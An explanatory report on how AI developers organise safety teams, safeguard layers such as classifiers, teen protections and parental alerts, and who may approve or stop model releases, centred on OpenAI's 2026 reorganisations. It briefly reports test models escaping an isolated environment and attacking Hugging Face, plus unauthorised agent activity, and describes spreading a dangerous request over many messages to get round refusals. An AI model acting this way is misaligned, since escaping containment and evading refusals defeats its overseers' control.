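# How AI developers organise their safety teams, and what this does to the safeguards in deployed models

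## Safeguards in a deployed language model and who maintains them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from an enormous body of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and then deploy them, which means releasing them to the public, mostly as chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude) and as services that other firms build into their own software. After its initial training, a model will help with almost anything, including things that hurt people, so its developer adds safeguards, which are any measures that limit harm from a released model. They include written rules and staff who work night shifts.

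A company's safety function is everyone whose job includes setting, testing or enforcing safeguards. It consists of safety teams, each with its own manager. Safeguards come in layers, so that one layer can catch what another misses, and different teams usually maintain different layers.

### The layers and the teams behind them

| Layer | What it does | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour rules | Set out how the model should answer each kind of request | Model policy |
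| Safety training | Adjusts the model so that its answers tend to follow the rules | Alignment research, with the staff who train the model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every conversation | Model policy and safeguards engineering |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Scan messages and answers, and flag or block some of them | Safeguards engineering |
| Access and age limits | Settle who may use the product, and which version of it | Safeguards engineering, with product staff |
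| Account monitoring and enforcement | Finds dangerous or abusive use and acts on it, up to closing accounts | Trust and safety |
| Release review | Tests a new model and weighs the results before the public gets it | Capability evaluation for the tests, governance for the procedure |

The titles in the right-hand column vary from company to company. Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what people intend. Capability evaluators measure what harm people could do with a model, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Model policy staff write behaviour rules in enough detail that others can train and grade a model on them. Trust and safety staff review reports, investigate accounts and ban users. Theirs is an older field, familiar from social media companies. Governance staff manage the company's published commitments and dealings with regulators, and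 prepare decisions for executives and boards.

Developers have to train models to follow their written rules. OpenAI publishes its behaviour rules in a long document, the *Model Spec* (2025), and acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. In December 2025, Anthropic explained that it rewards the model for appropriate answers during reinforcement learning, judging what is appropriate partly from feedback by real people and partly from data that Anthropic generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI model that scans the conversation while it goes on. Developers can rewrite a system prompt or move a classifier's threshold without retraining the main model, so they can repair or loosen either safeguard quickly.

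OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes how the company divided its safety work at the time. A preparedness team identified and forecast dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment research teams worked on making models robust and getting them to follow human intent. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies (which bind users, whereas the behaviour rules bind the model), monitored how people used released models, took enforcement action and passed what they learned to the teams upstream. Reviewers of flagged conversations come across failures that no test anticipated, and researchers need to hear about those failures to fix them.

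According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager*, the Model Policy team is part of a larger group, Safety Systems, and its focus areas include mental health, teen safety and catastrophic risk. In another advertisement, OpenAI sought an engineer to build internal tools that shorten the loop between policy, data and model training, for uses that include mental health.

OpenAI has since split up its preparedness team, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Other groups took over the team's duties, according to the OECD's August 2026 incident-monitor entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*.

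Anthropic divides the work differently. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a single Safeguards team writes the usage policy, advises the staff who train the model, tests models before release, runs the classifiers, enforces the rules on accounts and looks for new kinds of misuse. A separate research team studies how to make models withstand attempts to get round their safeguards. The Safeguards team's work across several layers visibly affected at least one launch. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Both companies therefore have the same layers, but reorganising one team will affect different layers at each.

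### A distressed teenager writes to ChatGPT

Suppose a fifteen-year-old who has used ChatGPT for homework for months writes one night, late in a long conversation, about not wanting to be alive. The following paragraphs trace that message through ChatGPT's safeguards, as OpenAI described them between August 2025 and August 2026.

OpenAI's evaluators tested the model in a release review before the teenager used it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that the company has begun to include tests against teen-specific standards, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, in its system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The company's most elaborate review procedure is probably of little help here, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) concerns severe harm, defined as more than 50 deaths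 or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Danger to one child is far below that threshold, so the child's protection depends on the ordinary safety tests and on whoever acts on the results.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents the system that estimates users' ages on the company's consumer plans. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), the system uses signals such as the topics a user raises, the time of day and the age of the account. OpenAI accepts that it makes mistakes. An account moves automatically into the teen version if the system classifies the user as under 18 or if its estimate is uncertain. But if it classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence, the extra protections do not switch on. OpenAI does not name the team responsible for the system in its launch announcement, but by the usual division of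 labour it would be safeguards engineers working with product staff.

The rules for the answer come from model policy. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, published in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), after showing a draft to the American Psychological Association. Under these principles, the model should put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline support, and urge the teenager to contact emergency or crisis services when danger is imminent. An update in August 2026 added that the model should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

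Research teams handle the safety training that determines whether the model follows those rules. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. In the same post, it conceded that these safeguards can fail in long conversations, where the model might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against them.

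Anthropic tested its models without their system prompt, so its published scores reflect training alone. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. The two test sets differ in more than length, so length alone may not explain the gap. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work with mental health experts on both policies and training raised safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations by 50%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so it is unclear how many unsafe answers remain.

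Safeguards also include text that a developer adds to the conversation. Claude's system prompt contains guidance on sensitive conversations. OpenAI uses a related method called safety summaries, in which a specially trained model writes short factual notes about worrying things in a user's earlier chats. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. If a teenager hinted at suicide last week and tonight asks a question that looks harmless alone, the note links the two. Clinicians from outside the company advised on when to create a note and how long it should be used.

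Safeguards engineers maintain classifiers that check the conversation as it happens. The classifiers block answers that breach the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. A router can also pass the conversation to a different model that responds better to users in acute distress. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists this measure.

The last layer of safeguards is human review. When OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious self-harm risk in a teen account linked to a parent's, a small team of specially trained reviewers looks at the case. If they find acute distress, the parent receives an alert by text message, email or push notification. Parents without a linked account receive no such alert. OpenAI announced this arrangement in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and accepted that there would be false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Parental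 controls in ChatGPT*, parents cannot read the conversations, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts.

In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. A month later it was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent. The police referrals described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) concern imminent and credible danger to other people. All of this is trust and safety work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a round-the-clock team for the company's most urgent cases, but does not make clear whether that team handles the alerts to parents.

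If the teenager sent the same message to Claude, a classifier would bring up a banner with crisis helplines. Claude.ai is for adults only, so if the teenager mentioned being fifteen, another classifier would flag the account for review. Anthropic closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. It relies on this age limit where OpenAI uses teen rules, teen settings and parent alerts.

### Teams, committees, officers and boards

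Four kinds of body turn up in any account of who is responsible for a safeguard, and news reports often blur them.

A team does the work day to day. The Model Policy team, for example, writes rules whether or not a release is coming. A committee brings together people from several parts of the company, who normally have other jobs, to look at particular questions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee that reviews risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, but it cannot approve or stop a release itself.

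A named officer is one person who holds a post with defined duties. Under OpenAI's framework of May 2026, those who may propose changes to the framework include the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer. In July 2026, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was reportedly leaving and Saachi Jain was to fill the post on an interim basis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

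A board of directors has legal authority over a company and its executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the most severe risks. In addition to its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Both the trust and the board receive the company's risk reports.

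The difference between a team and a committee matters most when a company dissolves or weakens one of them. A company that dissolves a team loses the people who did the work, even if every committee keeps meeting. If it weakens a committee, the tests may continue without anyone in authority having to discuss the results.

### Four ways a safeguard can change

A complaint that a company has "weakened its safety" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

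In the plainest case, the company changes its written rules for what the model or its users may do. Such a change can loosen or tighten the rules, and OpenAI's principles for teenagers tightened them. If the company publishes the rules, anyone can check for changes by comparing two dated versions.

Enforcement weakens when the rule stays the same but the safeguard applies it less reliably. This can happen without anyone deciding it, as when ChatGPT's safety training became less reliable in long conversations, or when content got past OpenAI's filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. It can also result from a deliberate choice, such as setting a higher threshold or using fewer reviewers. The evidence has to come from the product's behaviour, through tests or logs. TechRepublic reported that when the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental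 controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025, it found delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content.

Upkeep lapses when people stop doing the work that keeps a safeguard fit for use, such as re-testing it, updating it or replacing staff who leave. Anthropic commits to evaluating and updating its detection systems regularly in its protocol on suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI promises to assess its framework at least once every 12 months. Suppose the only engineer who re-tests a self-harm classifier moves to another project, and young people's slang changes. The classifier still runs under the same rule, but it recognises fewer relevant messages each month. Such a lapse can lead to weaker enforcement, in which case both descriptions apply. It can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the first sign is a missed test rather than a bad answer.

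Finally, a company may never build a safeguard. This category should include only cases where someone had identified the need and the product went to the public without the measure, or the list would be endless. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 but had no parental controls until September 2025, and in December 2025 OpenAI was still in the early stages of rolling out age prediction. OpenAI wrote that it had historically specified a single ideal behaviour for all users, and added protections for those it knew to be under 18 as ChatGPT grew. In these cases there is no earlier version to compare and no drop in a test score, so the evidence usually has to come from internal warnings, lawsuits or the company's own later announcements.

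## Where safety teams sit in the company

The managers above a safety team set its priorities, hear its bad news first and decide whether to pass it further up the company. Companies arrange this reporting line in three main ways.

A separate safety team has its own executive, who is responsible for safety and not for releasing products. When this executive disagrees with the head of research or product, the dispute goes to someone above them both, often the chief executive. The three lines model, a formal scheme in corporate governance, similarly separates the people who manage a risk from those who check it.

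Embedded safety staff belong to the research or product groups that build the model. They share a manager with the engineers whose work they test, and that manager usually has a launch date to meet.

In a divided arrangement, the company splits a safety task by subject among existing teams. One team might test whether a model helps with biological weapons while another tests whether it can break into computer networks. A team is responsible for each subject, but nobody below the manager those teams share has the job of looking at all the results together.

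Companies mix these arrangements. For example, a safety team can have its own name, head and staff while its head reports to a vice president of research. To compare companies, it helps to follow the reporting line up from an evaluator to the first manager who is also responsible for releasing models. For embedded staff, that is their direct manager, while for a separate team it may be the chief executive.

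### Where the main developers stand

Outsiders know most about OpenAI, thanks to leaked memos, job advertisements and a lawsuit. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, described the company's safety groups during the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, about 200 people worked on safety, in groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. Since the changes of July and August 2026, OpenAI has combined elements of all three arrangements. Safety has its own head, who reports to an executive who also oversees research, and specialists divide the most dangerous subjects among themselves.

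Anthropic's division of labour between its Safeguards team and a research team would fit a separate safety organisation or one inside research equally well.

AI developers' published safety policies are of limited help in working out where the other companies' safety teams sit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI model evaluator METR, lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that developers intend to set up internal and external oversight. A company could do so under any of the three arrangements, so that commitment alone doesn't show which one Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI uses. Arguments about structure therefore rely heavily on what happened at OpenAI.

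### The July 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

In the second week of July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a staff memo that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). Glaese became vice president of research and safety, a newly created role according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

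Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Putting research and safety under one executive is a natural remedy for coordination problems. But shorter release cycles also leave less time to find flaws, which could be a reason to give the people looking for them more independence.

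It is unclear how large the change was, because Zeff names the safety teams' new manager but not the person Heidecke reported to before. If Heidecke already reported to Chen, the reorganisation added a manager between the safety teams and the chief research officer. If Heidecke reported to someone outside research, the reorganisation moved safety into research. The Next Web evidently considered the change substantial, and counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

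Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found another AI company. The job covered model alignment, using written rules to reward models during training, and testing for dangerous capabilities, so one person was responsible for safeguards from training to release review. Both Zeff and The Next Web reported that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, and neither wrote that it was in protest.

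Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, also announced his departure that week, after nine years of safety research. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Glaese and Jain therefore took over an organisation that had just lost several people who knew how it worked.

OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 that week and acknowledged that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The reorganisation can hardly have caused this, since the company had trained and tested the model before the new reporting line existed.

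### The Preparedness team and the August 2026 dispute

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit. The team would research and monitor catastrophic risk, complementing the existing work of Safety Systems. Aleksander Mądry set up the team, and the company moved Mądry to another research role the following year, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

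After that, no one led the team for long. Weng and another senior executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, took over the responsibilities, but Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting in 2025. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would identify how people could use a model to do harm, run capability tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a release needed more safeguards. The post was in Safety Systems, so by then Preparedness was a specialist team within a larger safety organisation. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post.

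In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team responsible for preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relayed the story, the company had divided the work among existing groups, with subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk going to different teams. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had just disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The company called the change streamlining, and its president, Greg Brockman, defended it as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

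OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised to readers for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's removal as head. The Next Web added the denial above its original article, which it left unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

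Both sides agree that Preparedness work continues, led by senior specialists in each subject. They also agree that Scandinaro no longer heads the team but remains at OpenAI, working on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job, although Engadget also mentioned staff cuts.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times describes the specialists as belonging to other teams, while OpenAI says they and their staff are the team. If a team is a working group with its own staff and manager, OpenAI's account lacks the manager, since the spokesperson named no new head of preparedness, only Jain, who runs safety as a whole. The specialists and their staff may well still be working together, as OpenAI maintains, but without anyone whose entire job is to lead them. Staff lists from before and after July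 would settle most of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

The vacancy also has a small formal consequence. The Head of Preparedness is one of the officers who may propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework. While the post is empty, others can still propose changes, but a specialist in catastrophic risk no longer has a recognised role in doing so.

### The case for integration

The usual first argument for moving safety staff closer to research is timing. A model's developers make many of the choices that matter for safety months before launch, when they select training data and decide what to reward. An evaluator who hears about those choices at the end can ask for a filter or a delay, but it is too late to ask for a different model. Chen made this argument for the July reorganisation.

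A company can involve safety staff early without giving them a new manager. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness placed the role inside Safety Systems, but described someone who would work across research, policy and product teams and whose results would feed directly into release decisions. If that person heard about choices too late, inviting them to earlier meetings would have been a smaller change than a new reporting line. Defenders of integration can reply that invitations lapse when everyone is busy, whereas a shared manager is there every day. That seems right, but it would apply less to a company that made early safety review compulsory.

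Integration should also give evaluators better technical access. The Next Web, though critical of OpenAI's changes, acknowledged that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that the team's members can end up assessing models that other people know better. Putting biological and cyber specialists beside the engineers helps them get to know the models. OpenAI has also involved its teams more closely with one another in internal monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary now triggers a message to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

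The OpenAI example also supports keeping safety teams separate. Three teams can respond to the same alert without merging because OpenAI gave them the same information and the same instruction. Access depends largely on permissions, and a company can give a separate team the same logins and logs as the researchers. However, someone who has spent months with a model may notice an odd result that an outsider with the same file would miss.

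Aaron Holmes of The Information wrote in May 2024, after OpenAI had merged its Superalignment team into the rest of research, that several safety experts thought the earlier separation might have been a mistake. Separating safety researchers from their colleagues can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Researchers who expect the safety team to cause trouble have a reason to show it their work late, and a safety team that sees only finished work learns little about how to fix it.

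Safety staff who work every day with a launch team may come to want the launch as much as anyone, and they depend on that team's manager for promotion. Good relations with the team could then make them less likely to give a warning, or lead them to give a milder one than the evidence calls for. Sharing a goal with the team helps safety only if the manager treats safety as part of the job, which the reporting structure does not guarantee.

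### The case for separation

The main argument for a separate safety team is that its members are freer to oppose a release. Asking for another week is riskier for an evaluator whose manager has promised a model by Thursday than for one who reports to a safety executive with no launch to deliver. The Next Web reported that critics of the July reorganisation worried that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

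A safety team that can object to a release may still be unable to stop it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject what the Safety Advisory Group recommends. A separate safety executive would still have to persuade the same leadership. Separation is useful because it brings disagreements to more senior people before they are settled, but it does not change who makes the final decision. It may even make a safety team easier to ignore, because the people building the model do not need its cooperation from day to day.

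A single team can also spot risks that look minor when assessed separately. Suppose cyber specialists find that a model's hacking ability falls just below their threshold, and other specialists find the same for its ability to work unsupervised. A model with both abilities could attack computers for days without help. OpenAI's governance framework has separate scales for cyber offence and loss of control, so someone has to compare the results. If the specialists sit in different teams, a more senior manager or a committee has to do it.

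Supporters of dividing the work can point out that OpenAI still has people who can compare risks across subjects, since the subject leaders all report to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group brings together leaders from across the company. This only partly answers the objection, because a committee can compare only what its members bring to it. One team at OpenAI noticed signs of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May 2026, but the significance of those signs was not apparent to the leaders handling a related incident in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But this happened before the reported break-up of Preparedness, so the information failed to reach everyone who needed it even when a central team for catastrophic risk was in place.

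A separate safety team doesn't have to share the launch targets of the research and product teams. Managers responsible for both a model's release date and its safety have to trade one against the other, and the date is easier to measure. Everyone can see a delay, but a safety flaw may not show up for months, or ever.

Any team inside a company probably feels some of this pressure. A successful launch benefits a safety executive who holds equity, whoever that executive reports to. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and quit in October 2026, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Most of Robinson's three and a half years at OpenAI came before the July reorganisation,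 so if Robinson is right, the rush was also a problem under the earlier structure.

### The same flaw, two days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and on Tuesday its biology evaluators find a flaw. The model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus, but in four of 20 attempts it gave useful help when the question was spread over a dozen harmless-looking messages. A proper fix would take ten more days of training. The company could add a stricter conversation filter in one day as a stopgap, but it would also block many ordinary biology students.

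If the evaluators work in a separate team, they call their own executive, who is not responsible for the launch and recommends delaying it. The head of research replies that four successes out of 20 is weak evidence, and that the evaluators do not know the model well enough to judge. By Wednesday the chief executive has two written opinions and has to choose between them. The chief executive learns of the finding quickly, but fixing the model takes longer because the engineers who could retrain it work for the head of research and are busy with the launch.

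Embedded evaluators take the flaw to the research manager they share with the engineers. If the manager takes it seriously, work on the filter starts that afternoon, probably sooner than at any of the other companies. If the manager thinks it can wait, the fix is left for the next version. The evaluators may even agree, since they have been working towards the same Thursday deadline. People above the manager may never learn of any disagreement unless an evaluator is willing to bypass the manager and tell them.

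In a company that divides the work by subject, the head of biological risk understands the finding at once and can explain why it matters. But spreading a request over many messages might work just as well for computer attacks, and the cyber specialists, who are in another team, have not tried it. They will hear about it by Thursday only if the two subject heads talk to each other or share a manager who thinks to ask.

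Much of the difference would disappear if every evaluator had to report such a finding directly to a company-wide committee. The embedded team's manager could not suppress it, and the cyber specialists would probably hear of it. Where the team sits would still affect how fast the company could repair the flaw and how freely the evaluators described it.

The example is also a little unfair to integration because it assumes the flaw is discovered two days before launch. Embedded evaluators might have found it two months earlier, when ten days of training would have delayed nothing, and that is the best reason to embed them. Separation helps most when a problem turns up late and somebody influential would rather not hear about it. Knowing which of these situations is more common inside AI companies requires empirical evidence.

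According to OpenAI, its biology evaluators' finding would go to the research leader for biological and chemical risks, then to Jain, whose job is safety. The next person up is Glaese, who is responsible for both safety and research.

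## Who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

Glaese and Jain can warn those above them, but OpenAI's published rules don't give either of them the power to stop a release. A committee recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overturn the decision. Other developers divide these powers differently.

### Four decision rights

A decision right is a recognised power over a release or a change to a safeguard. People with a right to recommend can submit advice to the decision-maker, who may have to read it, and perhaps answer it, but can still do the opposite.

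Someone with a right to approve a release can stop it by saying nothing, because it cannot go ahead without their agreement. Someone with a right to block can step in uninvited and halt a release that everyone else has agreed on. A right to reverse applies after the decision, and is least useful when harm happens quickly, or when a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

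A safety committee whose approval is required can stop a launch. If the committee can only make recommendations, the chief executive can go ahead even when every member advises against it. The advice still has some force because it leaves a record that the board, the staff or a court might later see. Few executives would want to explain why they ignored it, but a determined one can still launch.

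Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company's leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. It also states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the group can't delay a launch by prolonging its review. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because a company may need to tighten a safeguard before a committee can meet, but the rule would also let leadership loosen a safeguard just as quickly.

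### OpenAI's chain, from test results to launch

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. The April 2025 version covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

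The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds little about who decides. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and uses it alongside the older document. In section 6, OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to its American and Irish companies and refers readers to Appendix B. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't name the person who judges what is acceptable.

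OpenAI may release a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It promised in August 2026 to develop the framework further, and Constantin (2026) reported a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI classified a model as Critical that September, it still used the April 2025 definition almost word for word.

Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release needs review, as does a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the SAG decides. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The committee therefore has decision rights over what OpenAI looks for, but not over the launch.

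Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might get past the refusals. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, but the SAG also considers other evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or an assessment by outside experts.

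A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each. It includes evidence of how well the safeguards work and an estimate of the remaining risk. Staff might rely on refusals, monitoring or access limits to guard against a malicious user. For the risk that a model acts harmfully by itself, they might rely on evidence that it follows instructions or restrict which systems it can reach.

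The SAG can respond to the Safeguards Report in three ways:

- It is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and recommends release.
- It asks for more evidence on whether they work.
- It finds them insufficient, and recommends better safeguards or a different kind of release, for example to a smaller group of users.

None of these is a plain recommendation against release, though the last would amount to one if nobody could build the missing safeguard. OpenAI also wants the committee to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is sensible when a small fix is enough, but it makes it harder for a member to argue that the model needs another two months.

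All recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the committee's final decisions when needed. A chief executive could therefore get more agreeable advice by appointing a different chair, without overruling anyone.

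This arrangement is in tension with OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The SAG assesses whether they do, so a launch against its advice would appear to break that promise. But leadership could disagree with the assessment, accept the remaining risk and maintain that it had kept the promise. OpenAI has not specified whose judgement of "sufficiently" prevails when leadership and the SAG disagree.

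The board has the final say and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but Appendix B doesn't require the committee's consent before a launch or set a deadline for telling it about one. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so leadership would struggle to keep an override secret from staff. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the list of what it will publish does not include the SAG's recommendation.

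### When a rival releases first

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and its only protection is refusals that anyone can bypass. People with bad intentions could then use the rival's model, so strict checks on OpenAI's customers would prevent less harm.

In such a case, section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

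This reasoning has some merit, because safeguards inconvenience honest users, such as a biology student whose question is blocked by a filter, and that is hard to justify if the safeguards no longer prevent anything. However, a second unsafe model can still add to the danger. Some people use ChatGPT every day and would never look for the rival model, and the authorities might shut the rival down. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor is also weak, since a company can remove most of its safeguards and still meet it if the competitor has almost none. A third developer could then use OpenAI's reduced safeguards to justify reducing its own.

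The public acknowledgement is probably the strongest condition, because it would expose the decision to criticism. But the SAG's ordinary assessment also takes account of the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The SAG could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a similar model is already available, and it isn't clear that OpenAI would treat this as an adjustment it has to announce.

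### The chains at other developers

OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the companies assigned the power to decide differently. Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. The officer, a member of staff, was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company designed and followed the policy properly. The officer's duties included approving decisions on training and deployment.

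An officer who must approve a release can hold it up by refusing, which nobody on OpenAI's SAG can do. But the officer need not be independent of research. Jared Kaplan, who held the post at Anthropic in 2025, was also a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and rolled back its commitment to pause. An officer with the right to approve releases can cite a published commitment of this kind when refusing one, without having to win an argument about how large the danger is. Without the commitment, the officer can still refuse, but has to defend the refusal as a personal judgement.

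The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 mostly leave the decision to senior executives. At Microsoft, staff prepare a recommendation for executive officers or their delegates. Amazon's evaluators report a dangerous result to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders then decide on release. Meta gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests or further safeguards before approving. Google DeepMind sends its plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal councils. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each major danger, who would be responsible for reducing it.

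| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | When the board must hear of a decision |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff who prepare the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified, though the board and the trust hear of the decision | What happens if the two disagree |
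| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | One or more internal councils | Not specified | Which council handles which case |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff who assess the risk | A leadership team | Not specified | Who belongs to the team |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | Who the delegates are |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluators, by reporting results | Senior leadership | Not specified | How the leaders settle a disagreement |
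| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Whether a risk owner can stop a release |

These are the arrangements of 2025, and companies may have changed them since, as Anthropic did. Someone may hold a power even where the table has a gap, since any board can presumably overrule its executives, whether or not a safety framework mentions it. But OpenAI has told its staff and the public that its board may do so, which makes it a little harder for the board to deny responsibility for a release.

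### The Astra slowdown

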